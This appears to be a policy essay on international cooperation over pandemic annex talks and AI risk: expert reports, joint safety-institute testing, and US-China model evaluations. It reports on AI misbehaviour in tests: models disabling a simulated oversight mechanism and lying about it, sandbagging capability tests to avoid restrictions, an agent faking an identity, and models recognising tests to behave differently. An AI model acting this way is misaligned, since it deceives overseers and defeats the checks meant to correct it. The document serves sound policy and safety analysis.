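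Genetic sequences make this harder than the influenza deal. In 2007 a company needed a physical virus from Indonesia, but now it may be able to start work on a vaccine from a sequence that anyone can download. Once it has the sequence, it has less reason to sign anything, so developing countries want the obligation in writing beforehand. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that more than 80 states submitted draft contracts in December 2025, and that almost every regional bloc called for binding contracts at the opening of the September talks. The remaining dispute is whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms, with WHO negotiating the rest company by company.

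The opening statements at the November session were almost entirely about this exchange. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, quotes Algeria, speaking for the African group, as rejecting "access by design and benefit by convenience". Pakistan told the meeting that countries would share quickly "when they can see what comes back". A month earlier, governments at the UN General Assembly had adopted a declaration on pandemics that called for finishing the annex, so they accept that the danger exists.

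Governments may still disagree about the size of the risk. One that expected another pandemic within five years might willingly give up a fifth of its companies' vaccines in exchange for early samples, while one that expected it in fifty might not. But the split between countries in the dispute matches who makes vaccines and who has gone without them much more closely than it matches any known difference in forecasts. According to the theory of the veil of uncertainty, governments should find it easier to agree because nobody knows where the next pandemic will start, but they do know which countries have the vaccine factories.

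In the talks, governments are bargaining even over how to define the danger. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the Third World Network, a campaign group for developing countries, shows that governments spent part of September on the meaning of "pathogen with pandemic potential". They had yet to settle whether to attach a list of pathogens, how to assess the risk from each, and whether to exclude influenza. In 2005 governments could accept four loosely worded questions because a "yes" led only to a report, but the definition in the annex would determine which samples a country has to share and which products a company has to set aside.

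## What international expert reports on AI have and have not settled

Unlike the governments negotiating the pandemic annex, the two main groups of experts who describe the dangers of AI do not have to settle who owes what to whom. Their reports are not binding, and governments do not approve either text line by line. This has let the experts write quickly and fairly bluntly, but it also means that no government has had to accept any particular finding.

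### Who writes the two reports

The *International AI Safety Report* began at Bletchley Park in 2023, when governments asked for a survey of the science. The UK government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair, set the procedure and gave him final control of the text. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and the panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

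| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Summarise the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task | Assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Choice of experts | A chair and more than 30 writers; over 30 countries and organisations nominate an advisory panel | 40 members from 37 countries, appointed for three years |
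| Role of governments | Their nominees comment on a draft; Britain supplies part of the secretariat | They appoint the members, and some give money |
| Who approves the text | Bengio and the writers | The members, by "broad consensus" |
| Timetable | About once a year | Once a year, plus briefs on single topics; first full report due in 2027 |

Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN panel. Developing countries wanted some way for governments to guide it and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which a separate advisory council would review the annual report and could add footnotes,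 but the panel has no such council.

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, while China, Russia and many American allies supported it. The panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese members, all serving in a personal capacity.

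That same month, the second full edition of the safety report came out without the backing of the United States, which had supported the first in January 2025. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. The US Department of Commerce, which was named in the 2025 edition, did not explain why. China stayed involved and nominated a member of the advisory panel.

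American officials may have disliked something in the safety report, or they may just have been withdrawing from international bodies, as they were doing on climate and health. The UN vote favours the second explanation, because the United States opposed the UN panel before it had written anything. Researchers from American universities still helped write the safety report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts.

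### What happens when governments do not approve the text

The UN panel first met in March 2026. According to a UN transcript, Ressa said at the launch that its members wrote the report in about a month and a half. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. No delegation could insist on weaker wording about AI deception or negotiate the removal of a figure it disliked, as governments did with the 2014 climate summary.

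The drawback is that governments have not approved a text they can be held to, whereas they do approve the IPCC's summaries. Bengio and colleagues state that the safety report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, and that the advisory panel gave "technical feedback only". The UN panel has a similar disclaimer. Publishing these reports has therefore not created a shared assessment, and governments would have to create one themselves by using the findings.

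States began to agree, though only weakly, on which AI risks matter when the panel presented its findings at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues summarised a July policy forum at which some participants thought the report had given the UN a diagnosis that extended beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others thought the discussion had stayed abstract. The General Assembly has asked for only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027, although the panel's members will serve until 2029.

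It is also unclear how far the panel's members agree. Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and as the minimum on which all 40 agreed. But the report claims only a broad consensus and says that no member is expected to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell which points members rejected, so Ressa's description can be read as a fair account of the drafting but not as proof of unanimity.

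### Why the UN panel made no recommendations

At the launch, a journalist asked why the panel had not called for an international body to examine AI models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that leaving them out made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. The General Assembly had asked for reports that were relevant to policy but did not prescribe it, so the co-chairs were also following their mandate.

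UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters, "We can no longer say we did not know," and urged governments, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). His remark makes sense for dangers that the panel documents well, such as AI-generated images of child abuse, but less so for those it describes as poorly understood.

The panel also makes a few mild recommendations. It says that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and suggests that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, may help poorer countries. A government that already distrusts the UN will notice that a UN panel is suggesting UN solutions.

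### How each report treats loss of control

Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for loss of control. An AI system would need abilities that let it escape human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gave it the chance, such as one with access to cloud computing. They then review the evidence for each.

Some of the evidence on loss of control is troubling. In one laboratory test, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it afterwards. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. But models lost track of long tasks and could not reliably copy themselves to new computers, partly because they failed identity checks. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems did not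 yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control.

They also explain why experts disagree. Some sceptics expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, and others expect that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. More worried experts make different forecasts about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. These explanations help negotiators because they indicate what evidence ought to move each side. Sceptics who assumed that AI agents could not work alone for long should be less confident now. The safety report used evidence from before December 2025. At that time, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and they can now handle much longer ones. Sceptics who rely on monitoring would need to see how often monitors miss something.

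The UN panel is blunter and much briefer. It writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI agents more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot manage this risk adequately. It adds that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that cases of agents failing to do so are accumulating. In its view, the gap between what AI can do and what people can control may lead to catastrophe.

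However, the panel does not define loss of control or mention that some experts think it implausible. One of them is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and has ridiculed the idea that AI threatens human existence. The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, and it does so on other subjects. On the economy, for example, it reports forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. Its examples of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions include jobs, biological weapons and the environment, but not loss of control. The members may have agreed about loss of control, or they may have run out of time. Either way, a sceptical government will find little in the UN text that addresses its doubts.

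Neither group gives a probability for loss of control, either as a number or in a term like the IPCC's "very likely". Governments with very different estimates of that risk can therefore quote either report, just as they could all sign the Bletchley Declaration.

The experts have come close to settling some narrower points. Both groups accept that models have deceived people in tests, that models can often recognise a test, and that nobody has a reliable way to keep a highly autonomous system under control. A government that disputes these points now has to challenge a large body of published experiments.

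The two reports should not count as fully independent confirmations of each other, though. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on the safety report. The UN panel also cites that report for several of its own central claims, including that the public largely depends on AI developers' goodwill for assurance that their models are safe.

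### The case for two reports

Pouget and colleagues based their view that shared scientific understanding must come first on biodiversity and radiation as well as climate change, though they accepted that it does not guarantee cooperation. Writing in 2024, before either body had published a full report, they also argued that no single body could supply such an understanding of AI, because its users would want incompatible things:

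- A report that covers only the risks of the most advanced AI can be quick and coherent, but it neglects the benefits that matter more to many governments.
- Governments are more likely to accept findings that their officials helped to write, but those officials slow the work down and may weaken it.
- Peer-reviewed research is the most trustworthy source, but the newest information about AI is often in company files or in papers that no journal has reviewed.

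Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would run a slow, broad assessment with governments deeply involved, much like the IPCC's. Independent scientists would write a separate annual report on advanced AI, perhaps under the OECD, the AI safety institutes or the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies.

Governments ended up with two reports, but neither is the slow kind that governments must approve. The UN panel's scientists and other experts write every year and need no such approval. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN could dilute the treatment of AI's risks and still fail to win the political acceptance that the UN can offer.

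The first fear has come true only in part. The panel covers seven broad fields, from farming to human rights, and spends only a few paragraphs on loss of control, compared with several pages in the safety report. But its wording on that risk is stronger, so the members did not play it down. The warning about political acceptance looks better supported. The United States, which has most of the world's large-scale computing power, voted against the panel, and no government has formally accepted the panel's findings. Still, it seems unlikely that the United States would have accepted a version with line-by-line approval, since it has left the IPCC, whose summaries it used to help approve.

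Pouget and colleagues' claim that shared understanding has to come first is harder to defend. The Bletchley governments declared that AI could cause catastrophic harm and then commissioned the safety report, so the report was partly a result of their agreement. Governments also limited CFCs before scientists had explained the ozone hole. In both cases, governments seem to have first roughly accepted that the danger might be real. The claim is well supported if it means only that this acceptance must come first, but much less so if it means that governments must first agree on how large the danger is.

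### Independence, delay and secrecy

A week after the UN panel's report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report left open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The panel does describe some safeguards. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the UN University staff who helped with the drafting answer to the panel on content.

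Other arrangements leave room for doubt about the panel's independence. UN officials run the secretariat, and the money came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor. Protecting the panel from large technology companies had widespread support during the negotiations, yet its members include Silvio Savarese, who has been chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. People with such experience know things that academics do not, and nothing suggests that any member distorted a finding. But an independent panel is meant to persuade governments that distrust each other's experts. An account of the members' disagreements and how they resolved them would probably reassure those governments more than a signed promise.

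Both groups warn that proof of a danger may reach governments too late, and their own reports have the same problem. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was uncertain whether AI would help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. By April, Anthropic's Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from 20 or 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, after its makers began using advanced models to look for flaws.

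The UN panel was able to include these results in July, but they did not answer the original question, because the ability that lets a defender find and fix a flaw also lets an attacker find and use it. An annual report can therefore be badly out of date on what AI can do and still be right about what remains unknown. This counts partly in the reports' favour, but a government deciding whether to allow the release of a particular model needs up-to-date information on what AI can do.

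**Secrecy.** The UN panel writes that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Pouget and colleagues had noted the same weakness in the early safety report, which relied on published sources and could not use classified or company data. Company staff reviewed the 2026 edition, but they could correct mistakes without revealing what unreleased models can do. The panel's account of Anthropic's Mythos also relies heavily on what the company published.

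If the most important evidence about a frontier model stays inside a company or a classified American test, even a panel of the world's best scientists can only summarise what others have decided to release. More time would fix the problem of delay, but not this lack of access. Some participants in the July policy forum suggested separating what companies should tell the public from what they should tell only official institutions and evaluators. An expert panel that publishes everything it uses is poorly placed to receive the restricted information.

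The General Assembly also barred the UN panel from military subjects, which leaves a gap that no company could fill. The panel takes this to exclude the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military. Its remit therefore also excludes human involvement in military decisions, the one point on AI weapons that Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on in Shenzhen.

### Scientists who agreed without their governments

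Some Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on red lines for AI before either body published a report. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small private meetings, began in England in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed a list of red lines. They declared that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its ability to do any of these things. Participants issued further statements at later meetings in Venice and Shanghai.

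A larger group meets in Singapore. Its report, the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab. The meeting had some government involvement. A Singaporean government agency helped run it, and contributors also came from the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes and from CAICT, the Chinese state think tank. No US government agency appears in the list of contributors.

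This group treats loss of control as a practical problem, writing that behaviour which undermines human control is "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". Its priorities include tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested, ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and clear red lines that people can apply. Scientists could list red lines in a few sentences in 2024, but two years later they still regarded how to tell whether a model had crossed one as a research problem.

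The Singapore group says it finds agreement easier than governments do because most research on managing AI risks helps everyone. Companies and countries compete to build better AI, but they lose little or no competitive advantage from this research as long as it avoids sensitive intellectual property. Contributors therefore had no burdens to divide, and the group describes its work as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". In James Morrow's model, honesty would be easier under those conditions.

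The agreement is real, but it is weaker evidence of scientific opinion as a whole than the number of signatures suggests. People who think loss of control is a fantasy have little reason to attend a meeting in Singapore on preventing it. Many of the same experts also take part repeatedly. Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin were all on the Singapore steering committee, and all four worked on or advised the 2026 safety report, so governments cannot treat each new statement as an independent judgment. This overlap has also kept Chinese and Western experts in contact while their governments quarrelled, which may prove more useful than the statements.

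### Have the reports changed any laws?

The clearest candidate is SB 53, a California law from September 2025 that requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its incident reporting rules draw on a Californian report on frontier AI and the *International AI Safety Report*, according to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the July forum.

The text of the law directly supports the first half of that claim. The legislature's opening findings credit the working group that wrote the Californian report and do not name the international safety report. The link to the safety report is indirect, through the working group, which cited the 2025 edition and used its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (those that come from the spread of AI through society). The working group's two lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott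 Singer, also belong to the writing group of the 2026 safety report.

SB 53 lists four kinds of incident that a developer must report:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

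All four would fit in the safety report, but most of the ideas predate it. The same state senator, Scott Wiener, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the first, interim version of the safety report appeared. That bill covered weapons of mass destruction and major cyberattacks, and required developers to report safety incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked for the expert advice that became the Californian report. Wiener added the main transparency rules to SB 53 in July 2025, a few weeks after that report was published.

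There is therefore good evidence that the Californian report influenced the law, but only modest evidence that the international report did. If the international report had an influence, it most likely influenced the deception clause, because SB 1047 had no close equivalent. Even then, lawmakers could have learned about the problem from the original experiments, which were widely discussed. The international report probably made it easier to defend provisions that their supporters already wanted.

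The claim about China is weaker. Participants in the same forum said the safety report's three categories appear in Chinese AI law, but the published summary does not name the law. The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but does not divide them into these categories. The closest match is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which is only guidance. It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its application, and the wider effects of its use. These correspond roughly to malfunctions, misuse and systemic risks.

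The dates are consistent with the safety report having influenced the Chinese framework. The first version of the framework, in September 2024, had only the first two groups, and the third appeared in September 2025, eight months after the first full safety report. However, the interim safety report had already used all three categories in May 2024, and TC260 did not adopt all three that autumn. Chinese experts also advised Bengio's team, so either side could have influenced the other. A drafting note or an interview with someone at TC260 would be much better evidence than the resemblance.

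Bengio, who chairs the safety report, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser on the 2026 report, chaired another. Some of the report's content probably reached the code, but the report's influence is hard to separate from Bengio's own.

So far, lawmakers seem to have taken names for the dangers from the experts, but not measurements of them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that SB 53, the EU's AI Act and the commitments that companies made at Seoul all call for assessments of severe risks but leave the method largely undefined. The EU's code calls for companies to use the "state of the art", but there is no consensus on what that is. Two companies could therefore comply with the same rule, study the same kind of model and report very different levels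 of danger, and a regulator could not tell from either expert report which was right.

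## How governments test AI models together

Governments have begun to test AI models themselves and compare the results. Nine countries and the European Union have belonged to a network for this purpose since November 2024, but China is not a member. The members have learned a good deal about how to get matching scores from the same model, but they have not tried to agree on what score would indicate that a model is dangerous.

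### Three exercises and a change of name

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of them take part through an AI safety institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) points out that the first three institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, had no regulatory powers. They can publish worrying test results, but they cannot keep a model off the market. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it is also a regulator.

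The network has published three joint exercises:

| Date | Models | What the members tested | Languages | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge | 14 in one test | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Response to requests involving crime, privacy or intellectual property, and to attempts to trick the model; hacking | 10 | Singapore, and Britain for hacking; Australia and Japan repeated one language each |
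| July 2025 | Two unnamed models for each subject | Fraud and leaks of personal data; hacking | 9 | Singapore and Britain; Australia, the EU, France and South Korea ran further tests |

The United States did not take part in the third exercise. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded each institute's role in all three exercises. They had found no later exercise by November 2026.

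In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and confirmed a new mandate and name, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The network's main product in 2026 was a guide to running tests. It completed the guide in time for a July meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The nearest thing to a fourth joint exercise took place outside the network that month, when the British and American institutes tested a Chinese model together.

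### Choosing a harm and writing the tasks

Every joint test involves at least six decisions, and some of them depend on which dangers the testers worry about:

| Step | What the testers must decide | Must they agree on which risks matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a harm | Which danger deserves a test | Yes |
| Write the tasks | Which requests count as harmful | Yes, for borderline requests |
| Draw out the model's ability | How skilled a user to imagine | Partly |
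| Score the answers | What counts as a failure | Partly |
| Set a level of concern | What score justifies action | Yes |
| Share the results | Who can be trusted with them | Partly |

The first exercise used school mathematics and other harmless subjects, so members did not have to choose which harms to test. In the second, members discussed which harms to cover, but Adan and colleagues found that Singapore built the tools that turned those harms into scores. The network has also tested models for hacking. None of its published exercises covers biological weapons, although governments at Bletchley had singled out biotechnology.

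The network is now abbreviated to NAAIMES, and its new guide, *Best Practice* (2026), also omits much of what worries governments most. It covers only tests that a computer can grade, so it leaves out uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people, and tests of how a model tends to behave, which are central to judging loss of control. The guide warns that automatic grading can push testers towards whatever a machine can score easily.

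The same disagreements arise on a smaller scale when members write the tasks. In the third exercise, they tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that members disagreed about whether some tasks were harmful, such as whether it is always unsafe for an agent to unblock a website, or whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. The testers settled such cases by discussion, which may have been fairly easy among nine mostly democratic members. A government that blocks websites for political reasons would probably answer the question about websites differently.

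Most of the tasks came from existing public collections, but Kenya was able to add its own concerns to the test by writing ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation.

Translation also changed the tasks. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts for the second exercise, and Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that literal translation was not enough. For example, a Farsi prompt that keeps an English name is less like what a Farsi speaker would write.

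### How hard to try

A model's score depends heavily on how the tester asks the questions. Testers may reword instructions, give the model more time to reason or switch off its safeguards to draw out what it can do, a process they call "capability elicitation".

The first exercise included a reading test in which some questions had no answer in the text. The American institute told the model to reason step by step and gave it detailed instructions, which the institute spent time improving. The British and Singaporean institutes gave basic instructions. The same model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American test, 77.5 in the Singaporean one and 73.3 in the British one, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

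The American figure was closer to what a determined user could get from the model, and the British figure was closer to what a casual user would get, so the difference didn't come from a mistake. Which figure matters depends on whom a government fears. A government that expects attacks by foreign intelligence services should want the highest score anyone can produce, while one worried about careless amateurs may learn more from the score a casual user would get.

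The network's guide accepts that testers may need different instructions for different models. It recommends improving the instructions on one set of questions, typically 70–80% of the total, and reporting results only on questions set aside from the start. Otherwise testers could tailor the instructions to the scored questions, and the score would exaggerate what the model can do elsewhere.

Governments can use experiments to check some decisions about how much effort to put into testing. In the third exercise, the testers gave models up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at a hacking task. When they doubled the limit to 5 million, the models solved almost no additional tasks. A sceptical government could repeat that experiment without sharing anyone else's view of hacking, but it would have to do so for each new generation of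 models, because a better model might make good use of the extra tokens.

### Scoring, and what the testers could not reproduce

On the school mathematics test in the first exercise, Singapore's institute initially scored the model at 89.9%, while the American institute scored it at 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to differences in how their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long they let it reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, but the British score was still 94.8%. A rule for models that score above 95% would therefore apply to this one under the American and Singaporean results but not the British result.

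Scoring an agent's actions is harder than scoring a model's written answers. In the third exercise, an agent passed if it refused a criminal task but failed if it refused a harmless one. The scores therefore combine two concerns, that AI will do damage and that it will be too cautious to be useful, and governments do not weigh these equally. One model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks and the other 14% to 35%, depending on the language.

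A model can also score well on safety because it lacks skill. One of the models scored eight points higher in Farsi than in English on avoiding leaks of sensitive information. The Canadian analysts reviewed its actions and found that it often failed to operate the tools it needed to cause harm. They expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

The testers also used other AI models as graders and compared them with human graders. The better AI grader disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the worse one on 23% to 41%. The AI graders tended to be too lenient, and some passed an agent that had started a criminal task and then paused to ask for more details. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya could check the Kiswahili results, but India, where most speakers of the other two languages live, is not a member.

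Several results remain unexplained. South Korea found that the larger version of one model did worse on fraud than the smaller version, but could not identify the cause. France found no pattern in the requests that models refused in only English or only French. On one set of hacking tasks, a keyword search suggested that faults in the test computers had affected 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, so the scores may understate both models' abilities.

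Even the published report is inconsistent. One model's pass rate in English is 60% in the French chapter and 57% in the Canadian chapter, perhaps because the two chapters treat unclear cases differently. In the hacking analysis, making output more random hurt Model E's results and did not affect Model F's, but the summary at the end reverses the two models. The main tests of fraud and leaks also used only one run for each model and language. With 156 tasks in each run, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

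These are ordinary problems in a young science. As in the seismic trials, no treaty depended on the results, so the institutes could publish their errors freely. They also learned from each exercise. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that they agreed on how to prompt the model before the hacking tests of February 2025, which avoided much of the argument afterwards.

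### One result and two governments

The network has not set a level of concern for any harm. It warned readers not to treat the results of the second exercise as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release, and its 2026 guide does not cover how to interpret results. Better measurement would not necessarily fill this gap.

Suppose two states test a model together and fully accept the result. They agree that this result is four times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. Before the test, the first state thought there was a 50% chance that the model was dangerous, and the second thought there was a 5% chance.

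By the rules of probability, each state should multiply its odds by four. The first goes from 1 to 1 (50%) to 4 to 1 (80%), and the second from 1 to 19 (5%) to 4 to 19 (about 17%). Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, yet the gap between them has grown from 45 percentage points to about 63.

If each state would accept a common rule once it put the probability that the model is dangerous at 30%, the states would still disagree about whether to accept it. A test result would raise the sceptical state's estimate from 5% to 30% only if a dangerous model were about eight times as likely as a safe one to produce that result.

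The test has not changed either state's decision. The first state was already above 30%, and a result of this strength changes a state's decision only if the state began between about 10% and 30%. The French institute advises testers with limited resources to work out first which results would change the next step, and negotiators would benefit from doing the same.

A second test of equal strength would move the sceptic's estimate to about 46%, but only if it supplied new evidence. Running similar tasks on the same model would mostly repeat the first test's mistakes, so an uplift study would be more informative.

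A reassuring result could lead these two states to agree more easily. Suppose the test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, which gives the ratio of four. If it raises no alarm, the first state's estimate that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to 20% and the second's falls to about 1%, so neither now wants the rule.

This assumes that the states agree on how much the test reveals. A sceptic who thought an alarm only twice as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one would still put the chance of danger below 10% after an alarm. Joint work can help most with this kind of disagreement. The two states could run the test on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and count how many it detected. Their starting estimates would still differ, since these might rest on secret intelligence or on a general view of how technology goes wrong.

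### When a model suspects a test

A test is less informative if a model can tell it is being tested. During the third exercise, one agent created a false identity and applied for a US Social Security number, while warning people to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". In English alone, the testers noticed at least seven cases in which an agent seemed to know its surroundings were not real.

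It has since become common for models to suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend). The network's guide advises testers to report any remarks a model makes about being tested alongside its score, but adds that a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

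A model's belief that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. An agent that thinks a crime is only pretend may commit it more readily than it would in real use. The greater worry is that a dangerous model will behave well while it thinks people are watching.

In the example, suppose half of all dangerous models recognise the test and then behave exactly like safe ones. The test now raises an alarm for 50% of dangerous models and still for 20% of safe ones. Because an alarm is 2.5 times as likely from a dangerous model, it raises the sceptic's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous to only about 12%. If there is no alarm, the worried state's estimate falls from 50% to about 38%, rather than to 20% as it would have otherwise. That state still wants the rule, so the absence of an alarm can no longer bring the two states to agreement.

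More realistic tests would help, and the testers in the third exercise recommended making simulated tools behave more like real ones. But two governments that disagree about how many models can hide their behaviour will draw different conclusions from the same test when it finds no problems.

### American tests of Chinese models

The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In an account of the network's meetings, CAISI (2026) promised to support "gold-standard measurement science" and to "advocate for U.S. interests". It also tests Chinese models outside the network, and its tests cover much more than risks.

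CAISI's first comparison covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 sets of tasks. CAISI found that the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it counted downloads and measured censorship. The model was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

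China's standard-setters have the opposite concern to the US government's about political content, so a model that freely discussed overthrowing the socialist system could do well on the US test and fail the Chinese one. The two governments could agree on how to count refusals and still disagree about whether a refusal was good or bad.

Hacking is more promising as a subject, because both governments would recognise a successful break-in. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, a week after its release. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the main results:

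| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks | None gave full control | 20 of 41 on average |
| A 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 on average | Step 28.5 on average |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the strongest |

The one complete attack suggests that Kimi K3 could break into a small, badly defended company by itself if someone gave it a way in. Real companies should be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a path for an attacker to follow. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

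The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The public versions have those safeguards on, so Chinese testers presumably could not reproduce the comparison without help from the American companies. By contrast, Chinese developers release the weights of many of their best models, so anyone with enough computing power can test those models without asking permission.

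CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the lag at about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Different choices of tasks could explain the difference. DeepSeek has little reason to falsely claim that it is behind, so the direction of the gap is fairly well established. These tests are therefore useful for ranking the United States and China, but in models of technology races, public knowledge of who is ahead sometimes makes close rivals less careful.

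At a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026, Chinese officials presented open-source AI as a development tool for poorer countries, in contrast to expensive and restricted American models, according to Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026). Their case did not depend on test scores. Yu Xiaohui, the president of the state think tank CAICT, called open source "good for all countries and all groups and all people". American testers treat an open model that will help with hacking as a danger, but a ministry with little money may be attracted to the model mainly because it is open.

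### A Chinese invitation to pool tests

The network began among countries on good terms with Washington, and China had no obvious candidate for membership. The Chinese AI Safety Network existed in 2024, but Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it and little published information about its work. Chinese institutions have since formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes.

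At the Geneva summit, CAICT launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems. Tanner and colleagues describe it as a call for organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. Pooling could save a lot of work, particularly for governments that cannot afford much computing power. But if Chinese and American organisations both joined, they would have to make every choice that came up in the network's exercises, starting with whether to test for forbidden political content.

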